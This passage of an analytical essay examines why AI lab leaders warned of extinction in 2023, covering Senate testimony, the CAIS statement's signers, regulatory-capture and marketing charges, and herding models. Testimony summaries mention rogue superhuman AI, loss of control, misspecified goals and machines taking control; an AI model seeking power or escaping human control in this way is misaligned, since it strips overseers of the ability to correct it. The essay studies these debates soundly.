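None of the ten questions was about these things. Four were about creative work and copyright, two about testing, two about what regulation he supported, one about children and one about legal liability. But Kennedy's first question, about which factors were most important for Congress to consider when writing AI laws, was broad enough that someone who had just called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority could easily have mentioned it.

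Altman was also more cautious about policy in writing. In May he had said he would form a new agency, but in June he didn't mention one. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future models more capable than those already shown to be safe, and compared these requirements to the licences needed for air travel or drug manufacturing. He also said that many questions remained open, including how to define these models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

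Kennedy also asked for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before release, which Altman had told him the law should require. Altman replied that OpenAI was constantly refining its process. For some risks, it set numerical targets, such as the percentage of a certain kind of output that a model must refuse. For others, it judged more broadly whether its understanding of the risk had settled enough. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. These practices are sensible, but they aren't a list of tests, so OpenAI couldn't yet produce what Altman had recommended for the whole industry.

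Altman gave Kennedy and Senator Dick Durbin word-for-word identical answers about regulation, which suggests that OpenAI's staff prepared at least some of the text. The answers are therefore probably a better guide to what the company wanted to tell Congress than to what Altman thought.

### Amodei's three groups of risk

Dario Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. All three had signed the extinction statement.

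In his written testimony, Amodei grouped the risks of AI by how far off they were, as he had at the Fortune conference two weeks earlier, but now called the groups short-term, medium-term and long-term. He added violations of privacy and copyright to the short-term group. The medium-term risks, two to three years away, included large-scale destruction, especially with biological weapons, and a shift in the balance of power between countries. Existential risk was again the most distant of the long-term risks.

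He told the senators that the long-term risks were "at least potentially real", even if they sounded like science fiction. He then said that he had signed a statement about these risks with the heads of other major AI companies and several prominent academics, including the two professors testifying with him.

This is one of the clearest cases of a company leader using the other signatories for support. He expected the senators to find the idea far-fetched, so he immediately showed them that he wasn't alone. He may have wanted safety in numbers, but this would also be reasonable if he were only thinking about the evidence. A senator who can't judge a technical claim learns something from hearing that two leading professors and several competitors agree with it.

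Amodei also made the statement sound milder than it was. He described it as saying that the risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect", but it said that reducing them should be a global priority, which is a stronger claim. He didn't use the word "extinction" in his written testimony.

He said he wanted to talk about the medium term because long-term risks were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to deal with easily. He thought it might be best to approach those risks indirectly, by working on more imminent dangers as practice. He also had something concrete to report from Anthropic's biology study. In his opening remarks, he mentioned long-term risks in only part of one sentence and left out the extinction statement. He told the senators that the medium-term risks had an "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

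The press, like Amodei, emphasized weapons. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) put them in its headline, although the article also mentioned longer-term risks to humanity.

According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Amodei told Blumenthal that the long-term risks, those from truly autonomous models, were more than two to three years away, but perhaps not much more. Asked about Auto-GPT, a program that made chatbots take actions on the internet, he said such systems weren't very effective yet but might be "a taste of the future", and he found the direction "quite concerning". By the end he was urging Congress to have safeguards in place by 2025 or 2026, mainly because of biological weapons, and warned that otherwise "we're gonna have a really bad time".

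Amodei also gave three reasons for building something he thought so dangerous. The first was that AI could bring enormous benefits, such as faster treatments for cancer. The second was that if the United States gave the technology up, its adversaries would build it anyway. The third was that the best protections against powerful AI often required powerful AI, so a company at the frontier was well placed to develop them and to warn others.

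The first two reasons are close to those OpenAI had given in May. The third is more specific to Anthropic and is hard for outsiders to test, because almost any work on more capable models could count as preparation for making them safe. But Amodei also wrote that strict safety standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome", which a purely self-interested witness would probably have avoided mentioning.

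### Bengio and Russell

The two professors were more willing to talk about losing control. Bengio raised "loss of control of superhuman AIs" in his opening remarks and returned to it repeatedly. He estimated, without explaining how, that good regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely to appear. Since some people would ignore the rules, he also wanted governments to fund research into defences.

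Bengio, sitting beside the head of an AI company, said he didn't think companies should run that research. He thought an organisation defending humanity against a rogue AI should have no other aim, such as making money. On his website, he gave space exploration and nuclear fusion as examples of the scale of public spending he had in mind.

Bengio also misquoted Altman's May testimony. He recalled Altman saying that if the technology went wrong it could go "terribly wrong", when Altman had said "quite wrong". This was probably a slip of memory, but it made a company leader's vague remark sound stronger in a hearing on regulation.

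Russell's central question was how people could keep power forever over entities that would eventually be more powerful than they were (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). He reminded the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. Russell said humanity had responded as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and it had sent back an out-of-office reply.

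Like Bengio, he worried about machines pursuing badly specified goals. He called this the King Midas problem, after the king whose wish turned everything he touched to gold. The problem was worse with the newest language models because nobody knew what goals they had picked up from imitating human writing.

Still, none of the three witnesses said "extinction" or "existential" aloud. Only Blumenthal did. (In the transcript Hendrix published, one of his mentions appears as "human extension", evidently a transcription error.)

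### What the witnesses asked for

At the May hearing, Durbin said he couldn't recall representatives of large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". He described the message he was hearing as "stop me before I innovate again", and said many senators had built careers on the opposite message, that the economy thrives when government keeps out of the way.

Montgomery replied that IBM had been asking for AI regulation for years because its customers needed to trust the technology. So a company could ask for rules without fearing human extinction. The six witnesses also wanted different rules.

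| Witness | Licences | Tests and audits | Who should enforce the rules | Other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, above a threshold of capability | Safety tests before release; independent audits | A new US agency | International standards |
| Montgomery | Perhaps, for some tools | Impact assessments for high-risk uses | Existing regulators, though she accepted that a new agency might be needed | Rules for particular uses, not for the technology itself |
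| Marcus | Yes, modelled on the approval of new drugs | Reviews before and after release | A cabinet-level organisation | Funding for safety research; an international agency |
| Amodei | Didn't ask for them by name | Compulsory tests during training and before release | A new or existing agency | Control of the supply chain; funding for better tests |
| Bengio | Yes | Independent audits | A single US agency | As much spending on safety as on capabilities |
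| Russell | Yes | Tests by third parties | A national agency and an international body | Kill switches; recalls of unsafe systems |

Amodei was the only one of the six to make the supply chain a main request. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips, the machines that make them and trained models away from hostile states and criminals. He argued that this would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict safety standards on its own companies without losing its lead. The plan depends on the controls working. He also worried that moving chip production to the United States, which looked likely to take five to seven years, might come too late, because he expected some of the worst dangers in two or three.

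He openly acknowledged the weakness of his other main proposal, testing. He told Blumenthal that developers would probably, at least once and perhaps repeatedly, judge a model safe and then discover that it wasn't. So he agreed that regulators also needed a way to recall models.

Russell thought recalls would help for a different reason. He had seen figures that put investment in companies trying to build AGI at about $10 billion a month, which no government agency could match. But a company whose product could be recalled for breaking a rule would have to spend some of its own money on understanding how its systems worked.

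Marcus warned that heavy rules might keep out small companies while changing nothing else, and Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate. Altman said the burden of regulation should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies.

### Comparing May with July

In May, Altman avoided the subject of extinction even when a senator read him his own words about it. In July, after the extinction statement, Amodei wrote to the same senators about existential risk and cited the other signatories. The statement may have made the subject safe to mention.

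The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Altman and Amodei ran different companies, and Altman was answering a question framed around jobs, whereas Amodei could plan his written testimony. Amodei also testified beside two professors who were there largely to discuss dangerous AI, while Altman sat beside an IBM executive and a critic who thought AGI might be 50 years away. The difference was small when they spoke aloud. Altman talked about significant harm to the world and Amodei about whether models might threaten humanity, and both quickly moved on to something else.

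Comparing one person's remarks before and after the statement is better. Among company leaders, Altman's answers in June come closest to allowing this. They don't suggest that he found extinction any easier to mention to Congress, although the questions were mostly about other things.

Blumenthal's view changed much more. In May he had assumed that a sentence about the end of humanity might be about jobs. Ten weeks later he opened the hearing by describing human extinction as a danger that many experts had raised, and told the witnesses that the dangers were "not just extinction, but loss of jobs". The statement wasn't the only possible cause, because by then he had read the witnesses' testimony and people in Connecticut had been telling him that AI was scary. But he did mention that many more experts than the three at the hearing had given the same warning.

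## Did commercial interest decide who warned and who stayed out?

Any rules Congress wrote in response to the leaders' testimony would also have applied to their competitors. Critics soon argued that the leaders were counting on this, or that they talked of extinction to advertise their products. If either charge is right, the signers of the extinction statement should mostly be people whose companies stood to gain.

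Companies differed most in how they released their models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sold closed models, which customers can use over the internet but can't download. Meta and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, favoured open ones. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that other people can run or change it. Strict licensing would be harder on open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

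### Who signed, company by company

The list that the Center for AI Safety had published by 31 May 2023 gives this picture.

| Company | Models in mid-2023 | Chief executive | Other senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | Sam Altman signed | Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati |
| Google DeepMind | Closed | Demis Hassabis signed | Shane Legg, Lila Ibrahim |
| Anthropic | Closed | Dario Amodei signed | Daniela Amodei, several co-founders |
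| Inflection AI | Closed | Mustafa Suleyman signed | None |
| Google | Closed | Sundar Pichai didn't sign | James Manyika, a senior vice president |
| Microsoft | Closed, mostly OpenAI's | Satya Nadella didn't sign | Kevin Scott, chief technology officer; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer |
| Amazon | Mostly closed | Didn't sign | None |
| Stability AI | Open | Emad Mostaque signed | None |
| Meta | Open | Didn't sign | None |
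| Hugging Face | Open | Didn't sign | None |

Four of the seven chief executives on the closed side signed, compared with one of the three on the open side. Critics would expect this difference, but with only ten people it is very weak evidence. If Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had signed, the open side would have had the higher share.

Mostaque is the clearest exception, since Stability AI was best known for giving away an image generator. By 2024 the list included two people from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that also releases open models, as well as a research scientist and a marketing director at Meta.

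Signing seems to have depended more on whether a company specialised in AI. Of the six specialists, counting Google DeepMind, which Google owns, only Hugging Face's head didn't sign. None of the heads of the four large technology companies signed. People who start companies to build AGI probably find it easier to believe that AGI is possible. The head of a large public company also has shareholders and many other products to think about. But Google and Microsoft can't have objected very strongly to the statement, because senior executives at both companies signed it.

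Elon Musk didn't sign the statement either, although he had warned about AI for years and had signed the pause letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported that he was backing his own competitor to ChatGPT after the letter came out. Two co-founders of his AI company, xAI, later signed the statement. Disbelief in the risk can't explain Musk's absence, but CAIS may not have asked him to sign.

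The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) didn't publish a list of the people it had asked to sign, so we can't treat every missing name as a refusal. When the statement was released, CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon or its generative AI partner, Hugging Face, had signed, but gave no reason. Meta's absence looks more deliberate. CAIS pointed out in its press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed", which suggests that it had wanted them to.

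### Why Yann LeCun disagreed

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had seen much the same public evidence as his competitors, but he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". Taylor (2023) reported his comment in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* two weeks after the extinction statement.

He gave several reasons in 2023 and later. Digital Trends quotes him telling the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". On this view, people want power over others because of human nature, and intelligence alone wouldn't make a machine want it.

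That is a good reply to films about vengeful robots, but it doesn't fully answer the argument that Altman made in 2015 and Yoshua Bengio made to the Senate. Their argument requires only that a machine finds power useful, not that it wants power for its own sake, as Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues explain in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025).

LeCun also thought that engineers could prevent this. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes his work on a different kind of AI system that objectives and guardrails would control. He said people and organisations build AI and can do the right things, so it isn't a natural phenomenon that people have to endure. This was his main disagreement with Bengio and Stuart Russell, who thought nobody yet knew how to specify safe goals. LeCun expected engineers to learn how as they built the machines.

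A third reason was doubt about the technology itself. In a 2025 interview transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that simply making language models larger would never produce human-level AI. He thought AI also needed to learn how the physical world works, remember consistently, plan and reason. Someone who believes this can accept GPT-4's exam results and still see little sign of danger in them.

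He did fear that a few companies would control AI. In October 2023, he wrote that if governments regulated open models out of existence, a handful of firms in the United States and China would control what people read and see, a prospect he said kept him up at night.

LeCun's employer, Meta, stood to gain from these views. The Decoder suggests that Meta may have wanted its open models to become a standard, like Google's Android operating system for phones, so it could earn money from services built on them. But The Decoder also argues that LeCun could have worked almost anywhere and may have started Meta's open strategy himself. If so, his beliefs influenced the company's business model at least as much as the reverse.

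The same may be true of the labs that warned. Hassabis had argued in 2016 that open AI research was dangerous, and Amodei started Anthropic partly because he worried about safety. So even if companies that sold closed models were more likely to warn of extinction, that wouldn't show that money caused the warnings, because the same fears could lead a person both to keep models closed and to warn about them.

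LeCun repeated his criticism after leaving Meta. Fortune (May 2026) quoted him advising people not to listen to AI company chiefs, because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He was talking mainly about jobs, though he also complained that warnings of extinction were depressing some high school students. He no longer had Meta's models to defend, though he still had an interest in promoting his own approach to AI.

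### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation so that the rules serve it at the public's expense. On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post that DailyAI reproduces. He told Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

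Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and had taught Altman at Stanford, made a similar charge that month. According to Business Insider, he told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction so that governments would regulate AI strictly. He considered that fear a "bad idea", and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he also rejected the idea that governments could make AI safer by imposing "burdensome licensing requirements".

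In June, a week after the statement, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction, but that he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt a duty to keep an open mind. He planned to talk to people who might explain the risk to him. By October he was questioning the companies' motives as well as their conclusion.

The charge relies on licences, audits and safety tests costing roughly the same however much a company earns. If they cost $5 million a year, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.5 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes this point about more recent proposals, arguing that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups don't.

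If the leaders were trying to capture their regulators, we would expect them to have asked for rules with high fixed costs, and to some extent they did. Altman's proposal to the Senate included licences, tests and audits. But he wanted these only above a threshold of capability, and OpenAI had said that smaller companies and open-source projects should be free to build below it. The rules would have had little effect on a startup making an app on top of an existing model.

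The threshold would have mattered much more to a company catching up with the leaders, especially one that planned to give away its best model. In 2023 Meta fitted that description better than any other company. So LeCun had good reason to see the proposal as a threat, whether or not Altman intended it as one.

The critics also had commercial interests. LeCun worked for Meta, and Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups. In December Meta and IBM launched an alliance to promote open AI. The Star's *AI's future could be 'open-source' or closed* (2023), an AP report from the day of the launch, found that technology leaders on both sides were lobbying for rules that would favour them. The critics' interests make their accusation weaker evidence than the same accusation from someone with nothing to gain, though they don't make it false.

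Capture can also mean weak rules. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about what capture of American AI policy would look like. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others, whereas Ng had focused on large companies using heavy rules to shut out small ones. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence, making it the most common answer. A company can set the agenda with an extinction warning even if it never calls for licensing.

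### What OpenAI did in Europe

While Altman was asking the Senate for regulation, the European Union was already writing its AI Act, a law that places the strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of it. OpenAI argued in a document sent to European officials in September 2022, which TIME obtained from the European Commission, that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

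The classification mattered because high-risk systems would need human oversight and extensive documentation. According to TIME, the draft the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. It gave their developers a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME it had provided the document at policymakers' request. OpenAI got much of what it wanted, but this doesn't prove its lobbying worked, since other companies wanted the same thing.

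Altman was less diplomatic in public. On 24 May 2023, the day he discussed existential threats at Downing Street, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he reversed his position in a tweet, quoted by CIO Dive, saying that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave".

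This was partly hypocrisy. Altman wanted governments to regulate AI but threatened to leave when one of them produced detailed rules for a product he was already selling. Still, he had been fairly consistent about which rules he wanted. In OpenAI's post of 22 May, he and his colleagues had asked for strict international control of future superintelligence and light regulation of existing systems.

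That combination was convenient because strict rules for future machines would cost a company nothing until it built one, while documenting GPT-4 would have cost money immediately.

When Europe proposed burdensome rules, OpenAI argued for lighter ones. This is strong evidence that commercial interest affected its requests, but it counts against Ng's version of the charge, in which OpenAI wanted burdensome rules to shut out smaller competitors.

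### Doom as advertising

Another charge is that the warnings were marketing, which could help the companies without any new law. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, had already made this charge in March 2023. For someone in Altman's position, he wrote, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". A product that might end civilisation sounds powerful enough that investors should own a stake in it and businesses can't ignore it.

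Others repeated the charge when the extinction statement came out. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called the statement "a 'look at me' by software people", according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023). The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that it wasn't clear who funded CAIS, and speculated that the publicity was connected to the companies' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared those calls to Facebook's earlier strategy of asking for rules and then getting a say when politicians wrote them.

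The leaders mostly played down the power of their current products, which is not what we would expect if the warnings were advertising. Altman told senators that GPT-4 was a tool and not a creature. Hassabis said that AI was nowhere near the danger he had signed a statement about, and he complained about hype. But a careful advertiser might also talk this way, because a future danger makes a company sound important without frightening the people who use its product today. The marketing theory is therefore hard to test, since it would fit both alarming and reassuring remarks about current products.

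If the warnings served a commercial interest, they should also have brought in money. Swoboda and colleagues cite figures showing that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase, and thought it simpler that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. This is very plausible, because ChatGPT was famous months before the extinction statement, so OpenAI hardly needed a nonprofit's help to get attention.

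Companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as Swoboda and colleagues point out about tobacco and energy. They also mention a whistleblower complaint to America's financial regulator, which alleged that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning the authorities about safety risks. If the allegation is true, it fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI wanted as much talk of danger as possible. It would also make the company look less sincere, and suggest that it preferred to control what the public heard.

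### Signers with nothing to sell

Only about a fifth of the signers listed on 31 May worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the rest were academics, including philosophers, physicists and climate scientists. These academics wouldn't have gained from a licensing system that kept startups out of the market.

This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the whole statement as a corporate campaign, but it is less useful for judging the executives. The economist Bruce Yandle described alliances of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that benefited when American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers made money selling alcohol illegally. LeCun's accusation was similar. He thought Hinton and Bengio sincerely believed in the danger, and that company leaders were making use of that belief.

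People who ran other kinds of business were worried too. In a survey reported by Taylor, almost half of the chief executives feared that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The survey included leaders from many industries, few of whom were selling advanced AI. But they answered in June, after weeks of headlines about extinction, so they may partly have been repeating what they had read.

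The leaders' earlier statements are a better defence. Legg warned of extinction in 2011, when DeepMind had no product, and Altman did so in 2015, before OpenAI existed. Commercial interests that came later can't explain why they first held these beliefs, although they could explain why they repeated them.

A warning can also be both sincere and commercially useful. If warning of extinction helps a company, its executives have a reason to do it whether or not they are afraid, so we can infer almost nothing about their sincerity from the warning alone. We learn more from statements that could work against the speaker's interests. Amodei told the Senate that strict safety standards might have to slow AI development substantially, and he called for compulsory tests that would apply to Anthropic's own models. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is some evidence against its sincerity.

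The extinction statement itself placed very little burden on its corporate signers. Salon quotes the journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that it did not call for a pause in development and encouraged policymakers to focus on reducing risk. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but it is also harder to explain Meta's absence by the burden of signing alone. LeCun's disagreement with the statement is the simpler explanation.

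### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics thought the warnings benefited AI companies by distracting from harm the companies were already doing. In his June letter, Ng quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who listed discrimination, surveillance, data theft and exploitation of workers among the harms that "AI doomsaying" obscured. He also cited an argument from The Atlantic that doom was "a decoy", because regulators who spent their time stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons would have less time for privacy or competition laws that might hurt technology companies' profits.

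Congress did have a bill of that kind, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023. Palazzolo mentions it in *Beware of Fear-Mongering in AI Regulation; Meta Scores Another Point for Open-Source* and suggests that AI executives who encouraged such fears may have had another agenda. But the bill's existence doesn't show that it displaced a privacy law.

The disagreement predated the statement and was partly about money. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers who study discrimination and similar harms felt that talk of existential risk had taken funding and political attention from their work. Some researchers on the other side dispute that this happened. Bristow and colleagues also found that the two groups support many of the same policies and agree that technology companies usually don't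 take responsibility seriously enough.

Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument by writing it out as premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies frame the public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

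A second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows from these premises, but Swoboda and colleagues thought neither had much support. Executives already had power and money, so they would have been prominent in policy debates anyway. Politicians kept working on present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias and fraud, and California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

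On the second premise, they argued that attention isn't always zero-sum. A rule that makes companies responsible for current harms may also reduce the risk of a future catastrophe. They cited evidence from 2023 that public interest in AI ethics and funding for organisations working on it had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased. They accepted that some distraction was possible, since a regulator worried about bias might spend money cleaning up training data, which might do little to prevent extinction.

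The paper is useful but a little generous to the companies. It found limited evidence that companies consistently frame the debate around future risks, yet OpenAI's post of 22 May did so openly. Interest in AI ethics held steady, but it might have grown more without the warnings. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

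Experiments can help show what would have happened otherwise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern.

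This is the best evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about the public, but it is weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about two things at once, while a Senate hearing lasts only a few hours and a regulator has a fixed budget. Still, at the May hearing, at least, senators spent most of their time on present harms even with Altman testifying.

### Why interest doesn't explain the timing

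Commercial interest helps explain what each company asked for. OpenAI wanted licences for future models and light rules for current ones. Meta wanted freedom to release open models. Anthropic, which sold itself on safety, wanted compulsory testing. These positions could change. By July 2026 OpenAI and Google had joined Meta in signing a letter supporting open models, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

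The timing of the leaders' warning is much harder to explain by commercial interest. OpenAI was already selling closed models and lobbying European officials in September 2022, but in the document TIME obtained, it was trying to show that its technology was less dangerous than the law might assume. It had wanted favourable rules for at least eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement.

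By spring 2023, ChatGPT had given OpenAI a lead worth protecting, and American politicians were starting to consider new laws. These higher commercial stakes probably made executives keener to talk to politicians, but they would have been a reason to talk about regulation in general. Pichai and IBM both asked for rules without warning of extinction.

The three labs' commercial positions also differed considerably. OpenAI was ahead and might have gained from rules that froze the market. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, and Anthropic had released its first public version of Claude only in March. Meta's leaders faced the same politicians in the same months but didn't warn of extinction.

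## Could safety in numbers explain the timing?

Fear of speaking alone might explain the timing of the warnings better than commercial interest does. A lab leader who thinks AI could end humanity may keep quiet while his colleagues would laugh at him, then speak up once several respected people have. He could do this without any change in his beliefs or his company's interests.

Economists and sociologists have modelled this kind of behaviour in investors, rioters and revolutionaries. In some of their models people copy each other, while in others they reveal views they had kept private. The difference matters because a copied warning is much weaker evidence of danger than one that somebody had been holding back.

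### Copying to protect a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's investments and ignore good information of their own. This is bad for society but can be rational for the manager. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest:

1. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and doesn't know which.
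2. Each receives a private hint about whether the investment will succeed. A smart manager's hint is informative, and a dumb manager's is noise.
3. The first manager follows his hint, and the second sees what he did.
4. The labour market later sees both decisions and the result, and uses them to judge how able each manager is.

Suppose the first manager invests but the second has a hint that the investment is bad. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, so a manager who disagrees with his colleague looks more likely to be dumb. If the second manager invests too and they both lose money, people can blame bad luck that would have fooled any smart manager.

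In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers may copy each other even without shared mistakes. If two equally reliable hints conflict, they cancel out, and the second manager believes what he would have believed without either. If success already seemed slightly more likely than failure, investing is his best chance of looking smart, so he invests regardless of his own hint.

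The heads of the AI labs may have been following others' lead. A chief who warned of extinction alone might look foolish if nothing happened, but once Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had spoken up, staying silent would look reckless if they turned out to be right. Signing a joint statement with competitors reduced both risks. Anthropic probably felt the most pressure to sign, since it sold itself on safety and could hardly be missing from a list that included OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

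The model requires a leader who joined the warning despite having private information that contradicted it, and there is little sign that any did. The closest evidence is Sam Altman's remark to Senator Hawley, two weeks before the extinction statement, that he had seen nothing to make training the next AI model seem too dangerous. But the statement doesn't say when AI might threaten extinction, so he could have believed both. He had also given a stronger warning in 2015, before he had a lab or rival lab leaders to keep up with.

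### Copying because others may know better

People can also copy each other without caring about their reputations. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined a queue of people deciding whether to adopt something. Each person has a private signal, good or bad, that is right more often than not. Each also sees what everyone ahead decided, but not their signals.

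The first person follows his signal. If the first two both adopt, the third concludes that they probably had good signals, which outweighs a bad signal of his own, so he adopts regardless. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from the third person's choice and is in the same position. The same is true of everyone after him, so a thousand people can adopt something because of what the first two did.

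These cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even when each person's signal is barely better than a coin toss, the chance that a cascade starts within the first ten people is more than 99.9 percent. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time, the formula gives about a 25 percent chance that people settle on the wrong choice. Their agreement depends on so little information that a small amount of new public evidence can reverse it.

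Someone in an information cascade sincerely believes he is making the best choice, but he is in effect imitating others, because his own evidence makes no difference to what he does.

This model fits some of the 350 other signatories better than it fits the three company leaders. A climate scientist who had never trained a language model had good reason to defer to Hinton and Bengio. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had more information about the newest models than almost anyone. They could also hear each other's arguments and read each other's research instead of guessing each other's reasons from a signature. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that when people can see the information behind earlier choices, they eventually see enough contrary evidence to correct a mistake.

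### Hidden beliefs that surface together

The model closest to disclosure is in *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989). Kuran wanted to know why revolutions surprise almost everyone but seem inevitable afterwards. In September 1977 a CIA study concluded that Iran was an island of stability, but the Shah fell 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive.

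Kuran's explanation was that many people had hidden their dislike of the government. In his model, a person chooses a public position, y, while privately holding a preference, x, and gets this much satisfaction:

V(y | x) = R(y) + N(y | x)

R is the reputation the person gains or loses by taking that position, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. Someone who privately opposes the government supports it publicly as long as the reputational gain outweighs the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes more rewarding. A small event can persuade a few people to switch, which makes switching more attractive to the next few.

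A movement that starts with people saying what they believe can also attract people who only pretend to agree. Some of the Shah's supporters, who had not secretly opposed him, pretended to support Khomeini once he seemed likely to win. Those who liked the Shah most held out longest, because pretending would have been hardest for them.

Hassabis fits this model better than Altman because he had been franker about extinction in private than in public. Kuran also warns in his paper that after a revolution, historians can easily find signs that it was coming, and tend to overestimate what people knew at the time. Someone studying the leaders' old emails could just as easily pick out the one that anticipates the extinction statement and overlook years in which the same person said little about the subject.

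### Making a danger easy to imagine

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines two reasons people copy others: they learn from them, and they want approval, so they avoid being seen disagreeing. It adds that people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The more people discuss a danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more plausible it seems, so more people discuss it.

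Kuran and Sunstein called the people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Despite the name, they can work for a nonprofit and have unselfish motives. Their campaigns sometimes cause panic over minor risks, but often do good by starting a debate about a serious problem that people had rarely mentioned. An availability cascade can therefore lead people both to copy others' views and to disclose their own.

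The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) fits the description. It compared the risk of extinction from AI, which nobody had experienced, with pandemics, which people remembered very well. In the CAIS press release, its director, Dan Hendrycks, pointed out that the public hadn't been paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19.

Availability probably affected politicians, journalists and the public much more than the company leaders, who had been thinking about AI for years. It may help explain why Senator Blumenthal took extinction much more seriously in July than in May.

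The size of such a wave is weak evidence of whether the warning is true. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared two resignation posts by people who thought their companies were neglecting safety. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million views. Jacob Coxon's, on leaving Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg considered the posts nearly identical, and noted that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

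### Five leaders and a list

Whether a group acts can depend heavily on who is willing to go first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters, but the idea applies just as well to five company leaders.

Suppose all five are equally worried about extinction. They differ only in how many others must have spoken before they will.

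| Situation | Thresholds | Who speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders speak one at a time | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five |
| The second leader is slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | Only the first |
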